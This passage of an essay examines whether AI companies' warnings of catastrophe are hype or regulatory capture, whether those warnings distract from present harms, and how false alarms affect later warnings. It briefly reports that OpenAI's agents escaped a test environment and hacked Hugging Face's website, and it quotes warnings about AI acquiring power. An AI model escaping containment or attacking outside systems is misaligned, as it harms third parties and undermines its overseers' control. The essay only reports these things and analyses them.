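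A warning that a company cannot reliably control its AI is harder to dismiss as marketing than a claim that AI can do anything, because it admits a flaw in the product. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems do what people want. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men.

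Even so, a company can profit from the fear that AI is hard to control if customers believe it controls AI better than its rivals do. Gioino notes that Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei as a pitch for Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud". It said he might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic released an update to its chatbot, Claude, on the same day. AI companies release updates so often that such coincidences are hard to avoid.

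The charge that companies use warnings as hype would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show investors or business customers the same description of an AI product, with or without a warning from its maker, and ask how much they would pay for it. If the warning lowered that amount, it would be evidence against the charge.

### Rules that suit the companies that ask for them

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulator can keep out a company's competitors, which the company cannot do itself. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture say the companies want something similar. If only a few firms can get a licence to build powerful AI, those firms can charge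 more.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how self-serving rules gain public support. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed legal shops for the day. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, while the bootleggers kept quiet and made money. The Baptists were still sincere, and the bootleggers' profits did not show that drinking was harmless. An AI executive can play both roles if he fears the technology and would also gain from the rules he recommends.

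In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks had made his career as a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups tend to dislike regulation, so his accusation also deserves some suspicion.

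The rules that Anthropic supported count against his version of the charge. The month before, the company had endorsed SB 53, a California law that made large AI developers publish their safety plans. Its main requirements applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they covered Anthropic but almost no start-ups. Lawfare also noted that Amodei repeatedly asked for rules that would spare smaller companies not working on the most advanced AI.

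Anthropic's rivals also include developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone can run or alter the model. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) criticized two ideas in Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*: compulsory outside testing of models above a certain threshold, and protection of model weights. A company with plenty of capital and a compliance department can absorb the cost of such rules, but most publishers of open weights cannot. A duty to guard weights is also awkward for a developer whose approach is to publish them. The Context praised much of the essay but called Amodei's failure to address this effect on open-weight developers "a conspicuous gap".

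This is a better argument than Sacks's because it identifies specific rules and the competitors they would hurt. The rules may still be a good idea. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so if advanced models are as dangerous as Amodei thinks, there is a case for restricting their release even though Anthropic would benefit. Companies sometimes profit from sound regulation, as the chemical firm DuPont expected to when it backed limits on the CFCs it made and prepared to sell replacements.

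Other critics say the industry's real aim is to avoid regulation altogether. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, describes what he calls a feint, in which technology leaders talk publicly about the need for regulation while lobbying against it in private. He says that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

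Mulgan's account conflicts with the capture charge, as the *Nature* editorial's claim about regulation did. He and Sacks may both be right about different companies, since Mulgan's main examples are Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, while Sacks was attacking Anthropic. A single company could also fit both accounts if it supported a mild national law in the hope that it would replace stricter state ones. Checking which bills a company's lobbyists support, and whether those bills would bind the company itself, would help show which account fits. Total lobbying spending does not show whether the money was used to support or oppose regulation.

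### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all these suspicions are plainly wrong. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning about AI in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until he left to speak out. Still, Hinton has kept warning without a Google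 salary, and Bengio spent his career at a university.

Independent experts who give the same warning weaken the suspicion a good deal, because people who distrust companies can hear it from someone else. Yet the experts' concern does not show why an executive repeats it, just as Baptists' moral opposition to alcohol did not show why bootleggers supported restrictions on its sale.

Alexander's second point is about sincerity. He links to a 62-page record of Amodei discussing the risks of superintelligence in October 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not yet work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley,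 who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman also warned on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

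It is very unlikely that Amodei was preparing in 2013 to market a company he would found eight years later, so the record is strong evidence that he believes in the danger. It is weaker evidence about why he publishes a particular essay in a particular month, or why he prefers one rule to another, because someone who sincerely fears a danger may still recommend the remedy he sells. The record also does not rule out a knowledge bias. Someone who has spent 13 years discussing a danger with others who believe in it may no longer see the weaknesses in the argument, or may understand it better than newcomers do.

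Ng's complaints and the airlines' refusal to mention crashes give some support to the third point, that the plots would be bad business. The point is less convincing against the suspicion of capture than against the suspicion of hype, because scaring customers to impress them is a risky way to sell software, while persuading a government to restrict one's competitors is a well-known way to make money. The survival of Stigler's theory suggests that this sometimes works.

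### Four people who spoke out

Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* mentions dozens of people who left AI companies and then warned about the technology. How much they lost by doing so varied widely.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He was 75 and had sold a company to Google a decade earlier, so the money he gave up probably mattered little to him. But his warning also required him to question technology he had helped to invent, and scientists seldom volunteer that their life's work may have been a mistake. He told reporters that he had changed his mind about it, having once thought that general AI was decades away. Hinton was also one of the very few eminent founders of the field, so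 his departure is much less likely to be a fluke than that of one engineer among thousands.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. He expected to lose his shares when he refused, but OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, and he kept them. His refusal is good evidence that he valued the freedom to criticize OpenAI at more than $2 million. It does not show that his criticisms were correct, or that his estimate of about an 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is close to right. He has since started a non-profit organization that warns about AI, which gives him a professional interest in the subject, though a much smaller one than the equity he was ready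 to give up.

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported in September that it hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon could have waited two months, collected his shares and then resigned with the same message. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would surely have waited. But he did not yet own the shares he gave up, and he still has equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if frightening people really does raise the value of AI companies. He also gained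 enormous publicity, which some people want more than money, although The Next Web reported that he was leaving the industry.

Critics focused on what Coxon had left out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought giving up the shares showed he was "putting his money where his mouth is", but objected that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, who said Coxon was not revealing any non-public information and so was not really blowing the whistle. Coxon's comments to Axios partly support this criticism. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

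Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, was much harsher. He dismissed Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic "for all of four months", without mentioning Coxon's years at OpenAI. He called the idea of extinction by software a completely unsubstantiated claim by people without the experience or credentials to make it. He also treated the warning as a claim that software would gain human-level awareness. In the passages quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Coxon instead described systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", neither of which requires any awareness.

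A costly signal is evidence only of honesty, so it does not answer Bode's objection, which is about competence. Coxon made two claims. The first was that AI could kill everyone, and three years of training models do not make anyone an authority on that. The second was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could. He was an excellent witness to that belief because he had worked beside them at two companies.

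Several of his former colleagues who kept their jobs also confirmed the second claim. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. Lichtenberg adds that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of development. These statements make it hard to argue that Coxon was just the lone eccentric found in any large workforce. They do not rule out a shared knowledge bias, because people who work on safety at Anthropic were mostly worried before they chose the job.

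People who gave up more by resigning did not get more public attention. Lichtenberg compares the reach of several resignation posts. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although he was less senior than Leike and his message was not new. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already made people receptive. Forlini points to the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face, which gave people a real example to think about.

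Lichtenberg also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Each person who repeats the claim makes it more familiar to the next, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views are not a reason to believe Coxon over Sharma, or to disbelieve him.

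The fourth speaker, Amodei, did not resign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published shortly after Coxon's post, he wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He acknowledged that such advocacy gets Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture. He also said that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a claim that illustrates Serazio's point.

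The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had noted similar timing in June, when Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown only days after its confidential filing. Critics called such warnings "doom marketing". But a call to slow down would not obviously please investors, who would be buying shares in the hope of growth. Companies that sell shares must also tell investors about serious risks, and a chief executive who played down a danger in public while the prospectus described it could get into trouble. A company may therefore warn of a danger before a share offering for legal reasons that have little to do with hype or conscience.

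A company gives up little just by calling for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's June proposal was conditional on other developers around the world agreeing and on some way of enforcing the agreement. These conditions are reasonable if the danger comes from a race, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind. They also meant that Anthropic would give up nothing unless the other developers accepted, and if they did, a company near the front would keep its position.

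OpenAI's behaviour shows why listeners should look at what a company does as well as what it says. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that can improve itself was risky, and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. Two days later, Nolan reports, the company told journalists that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Pachocki may well have meant what he wrote, since someone can want a rule that would stop him and still carry on until it exists.

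Amodei later offered something closer to a costly signal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed a delay in training on 30 November, in a second part to his September essay. A delay can cost an AI company customers and revenue. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the company would have trained the model sooner if it had not been worried. Companies postpone projects for many ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell the difference.

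People sometimes notice when a company acts on its principles even though doing so hurts it. From 23 March to 3 April 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* collected answers to open-ended questions about AI from 1,087 American adults. Most had little to say about particular companies, and some assumed that profit came first. But supporters of both parties praised Anthropic's refusal to cooperate with the government on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the government blacklisted the company, some respondents took it as proof that Anthropic had meant what it said. People who admired the refusal could see that it had hurt the company, but the dispute had nothing to do with extinction, and they may not believe Amodei about that.

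## Whether catastrophic warnings distract from present harms

Even a sincere warning may do harm if it takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. The best-known statements of this objection date from 2023. On 22 March that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an influential paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models.

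Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development nine days after it appeared. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they called AI's harms "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of urgent harms: worker exploitation, data theft, a surge in synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype".

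In June the editors of *Nature* published the editorial that Price later criticized, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Besides accusing people of sleight of hand, they complained that talk of doom encourages countries to race to develop AI, including military AI, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both complaints.

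The charge is strongest as a claim about who gets heard. Parliaments, newspapers and charities can deal with only so many problems at once, and the head of an AI company has far more power to set their agenda than a man arrested because of a facial recognition error. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers suggest that people take cues from each other about what matters, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. If famous scientists and executives warn of extinction, hearings, articles and grants may focus on it too, and companies get to discuss products they have not built instead of the ones they sell.

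Warnings could distract the public, the press, or lawmakers and funders, and evidence about one group is poor evidence about the others. For example, a voter may stay just as angry about biased hiring software while her senator spends the year on the risk of bioweapons.

### The finite pool of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, which would explain why most people prefer to get two pieces of bad news on different days. Elke Weber, who studies decisions about the environment, extended the idea to worry. If people have a finite pool of worry, becoming more worried about one threat should make them less worried about others.

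Early studies gave some support to the idea that worry about one problem reduces worry about others. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes research on Argentine farmers, among whom greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. It also describes research suggesting that the recession that began in 2008 reduced concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. But a recession also changes what politicians say about expensive environmental rules, and people may have worried less because of that.

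The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened nearly everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of the four measures. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that the climate was changing and that humans were responsible. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid-19.

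The same researchers found that people talked about climate much less during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of tweets from Britain in the year before the pandemic, but in 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. The added volume of tweets about Covid-19 cannot fully explain this drop. Even if a fifth of all tweets had been about the pandemic, and every other subject's share had shrunk equally, climate would still have appeared in 0.116 per cent. Lockdown may have reduced talk about climate more than other subjects by ending the street protests that had kept it in the news.

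Other researchers found the same split between talk and worry. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted links that Americans shared on Facebook and found that climate content fell by 80 per cent in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

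The results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek note that during the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. They also describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned Covid-19 or Russian aggression than when it discussed the climate alone. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52 per cent said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49 per cent were rather or very worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years. They ran the survey only once, so it cannot show whether Ukrainians had worried more before the invasion.

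Pandemics and climate change are also separate subjects, with their own experts and government departments, whereas extinction and biased software are both AI stories. Someone who reads about one may go on to read about the other, or an editor who wants one AI story a day may have to choose between them. The claim that catastrophic warnings distract from present harms therefore needs evidence about AI itself.

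### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

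The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topic would differ between groups but the writing style would not. Participants then rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

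The catastrophic headlines modestly increased fear of catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after catastrophic headlines | Adjusted p-value |
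|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

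A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so about three p-values would have fallen below 0.05 even if no headline had any effect. They adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception is the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study, which just missed significance and is the best evidence that warnings distract. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one from each category. Working back from the reported p-values, the third study is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points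 in either likelihood or impact. The second study was half British, so differences between countries could partly explain why the results differ. The article's title is a little too confident, but any distraction of this kind is probably small.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. This fits the message test, in which messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's fairly cautious summary that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present ones.

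An experiment that takes a few minutes cannot reproduce years of news. The control group read no headlines, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. Comparing the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to that situation. Participants also rated each danger separately, so someone can give both an 8 and still write to her representative about only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that catastrophic warnings distract individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

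### News, grants and laws

Many critics were worried about institutions from the start. Sarah Myers West, managing director of a research group that studies AI's social effects, said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about existential risk. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, told readers that he was closer to that camp than to the one focused on present harms. He looked for signs that attention to existential risk had distracted from present harms. He considered each piece of his evidence weak, but thought that together the pieces gave some reason to doubt that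 it had.

Grunewald had no direct count of news stories, so he measured attention by Google searches. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" rose after existential risk became prominent in the spring of 2023. Interest in AI was growing generally, so he used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that wider growth. For most of his 14 topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He named copyright as a possible exception, with an estimated fall of 0.3 standard deviations, but his figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics". The model showed clear increases for only two topics, Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.

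That pattern would make sense if journalists covering extinction warnings asked well-known critics to respond. The critics would become more famous without the public hearing much more about biased software. Several of them also gained Twitter followers faster in those months, and some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction. Grunewald acknowledged that his model probably left out other influences, so two falls and two rises are weak evidence either way.

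Foundation grants are evidence against a collapse in funding for work on present harms after the pause letter. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to change direction, and nobody knows what they would have given without the letter. They had also backed critics of the industry for years, so they were among the donors least likely to move their money away from present harms.

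Policymakers did not ignore present harms either. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he saw it as an obstacle to innovation, not because of fears about extinction. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round-table discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald accepted as some evidence that such concerns crowd out attention to present harms. The organizers replied that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

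Swoboda and colleagues also concluded that the charge was largely unsupported. They pointed out that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of doom, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The California example is weaker now, because a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. Their article is not independent confirmation, because it relies on Grunewald for much of its evidence, and one of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They conceded that priorities can conflict. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

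Critics and defenders can both have accurate figures, because present harms can get a smaller share of attention but more attention in total. Suppose a legislature held four hearings on AI last year, all about present harms, and holds ten this year, five of them about catastrophe. The share about present harms falls from all to half, but the number rises from four to five. The six extra hearings also had to replace hearings on something else, perhaps housing or farming. Richards and his colleagues thought that focusing on extinction by AI could distract from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, and neither the headline experiments nor Grunewald's data on AI can rule that out.

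It is also doubtful that all AI companies want the distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. If talk of extinction protected companies from scrutiny of their present conduct, Meta had as much reason as anyone to encourage it. But Meta was then publishing its models' weights, and rules meant to prevent catastrophe threatened that business, so Clegg's view suited his employer, just as the opposite view may suit Anthropic. Mulgan's complaint that technology leaders call for regulation while lobbying against it applies whichever danger they mention.

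### Whose harms count

In a hypothetical town, the water in one poor district contains lead. The council calls an emergency meeting about the risk that a dam will burst, and leaves the budget for new pipes unchanged. Although the dam meeting took no money from the pipes, people in the district may still resent that the council treated a danger as an emergency only when it also threatened the rich.

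Much of the distraction charge's appeal is of this kind, and measuring worry or spending will not remove it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In the Stochastic Parrots statement, she and her colleagues refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. These harms often fall on people with little influence, and an executive who calls extinction the greatest danger can seem to be telling them their injuries are minor.

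A catastrophe would also harm the people whom technology already harms. Someone who has lost a job to a biased algorithm has as much to lose from human extinction as an executive does. Many people seem able to worry about both. Liberals, who generally worry more about discrimination than conservatives do, had also become more worried about extinction by September 2026.

The charge is also more persuasive to people who think the catastrophe is unlikely. If there is no real chance that AI will cause extinction, every hearing on that risk is a waste, even if the number of hearings on bias doubles. If the chance is one in ten, five hearings are far too few. Grunewald came to think the distraction argument was not very important, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to dispute.

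Price thought a single system of regulation should cover both present harms and possible catastrophes, partly because decisions made about a technology now can limit later choices. The two camps want some of the same things. The Stochastic Parrots statement asked for transparency and accountability, and a duty to report accidents or admit outside inspectors could expose a discriminatory system as well as a dangerous one. Other remedies address only one camp's concerns. Licensing the most powerful models would do little for a man the police arrested because a much simpler program mistook his face for someone else's.

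## What false alarms and averted disasters do to later warnings

If a warning takes up hearings and budgets and the danger never arrives, people may be slower to act on the next one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raised false alarms until the villagers ignored his cries about a real wolf. The fable is a simple case because the boy was lying. People who warn about technology usually mean it, and sometimes the danger fails to arrive because others listened.

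### Counting false alarms

Weather forecasters measure how often they cry wolf with the false alarm ratio, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all warnings issued. Suppose they issue 100 tornado warnings in a year. Tornadoes follow 25 of the warnings, and another 10 tornadoes strike with no warning. The false alarm ratio is 75 out of 100, or 75 per cent. The forecasters also caught 25 of the 35 tornadoes, or 71 per cent. These invented figures are close to the American ones given by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

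Warnings can be good even when the ratio of false alarms is high. In the factory example, the £10 million safety system was worth buying if the chance of a £1 billion leak was above 1 per cent. An engineer who warned 20 factories, each with a 5 per cent chance of a leak, would on average be wrong about 19 of them. The safety systems would cost £200 million and prevent £1 billion of damage, but the owners might have stopped listening by the tenth warning.

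Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning only when they are surer, but then they miss more storms. Institutions can also lose a great deal of trust when they miss a disaster, as the British government did when its reassurances about BSE proved wrong.

### Whether people stop listening

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock over several minutes, and volunteers could take steps to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Unlike a cancelled shock, a tornado that misses a town does not suggest that the person who gave the warning was bluffing, so the effect could be weaker outside a laboratory.

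In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as storm strength. They estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so something else about those places may explain part of the difference. The Christian Science Monitor later reported, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning, although their skill had not changed. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in having fewer false alarms, despite the risk of missing a storm.

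LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with a game about icy roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's doctoral dissertation (2014), describes the game in detail. Students played the manager of a road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, using a threshold that varied between groups.

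| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the advice more as false alarms fell, even though the advice they trusted most missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. They followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. When they saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to their trust, compliance or decisions.

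Telling students the chance of freezing helped more. With the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night. The best possible figure was $920, so this closed almost half the gap. The students were playing for small prizes, and the false alarm ratio varied only from 53 to 68 per cent, so a wider range might have had a larger effect. But *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, also found that probabilities worked better than flat instructions, because false certainty made the instructions more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

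Surveys of people who have lived through real warnings have produced conflicting evidence on whether people are less likely to protect themselves where false alarms are more common. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 804 Americans, mostly conducted within a month of a tornado warning in their area. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, though the association was weak. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no significant link between the local false alarm ratio and taking action.

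They also found that residents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted on a warning, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The odds rose by about 8 per cent for every ten-percentage-point increase in a resident's estimate of the false alarm ratio. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Most residents said they felt relieved after a false alarm. Fifty-eight per cent said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. People may overstate how sensibly they will behave.

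An average can also hide opposite reactions. Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that after a predicted earthquake did not happen, some people rated the news about it as more credible than before and others as less credible.

The studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. What authorities do afterwards may matter as much as the number of false alarms. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises them to explain what happened, because people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond just as well to the next one.

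### Why people miscount

Residents in Lim and colleagues' survey estimated the local false alarm ratio at 39 per cent on average, when it was about 87 per cent. Their estimates did not correlate with the true figures. Almost a third of the residents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. In the earlier survey, 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the ratio in most of their areas was above 50 per cent.

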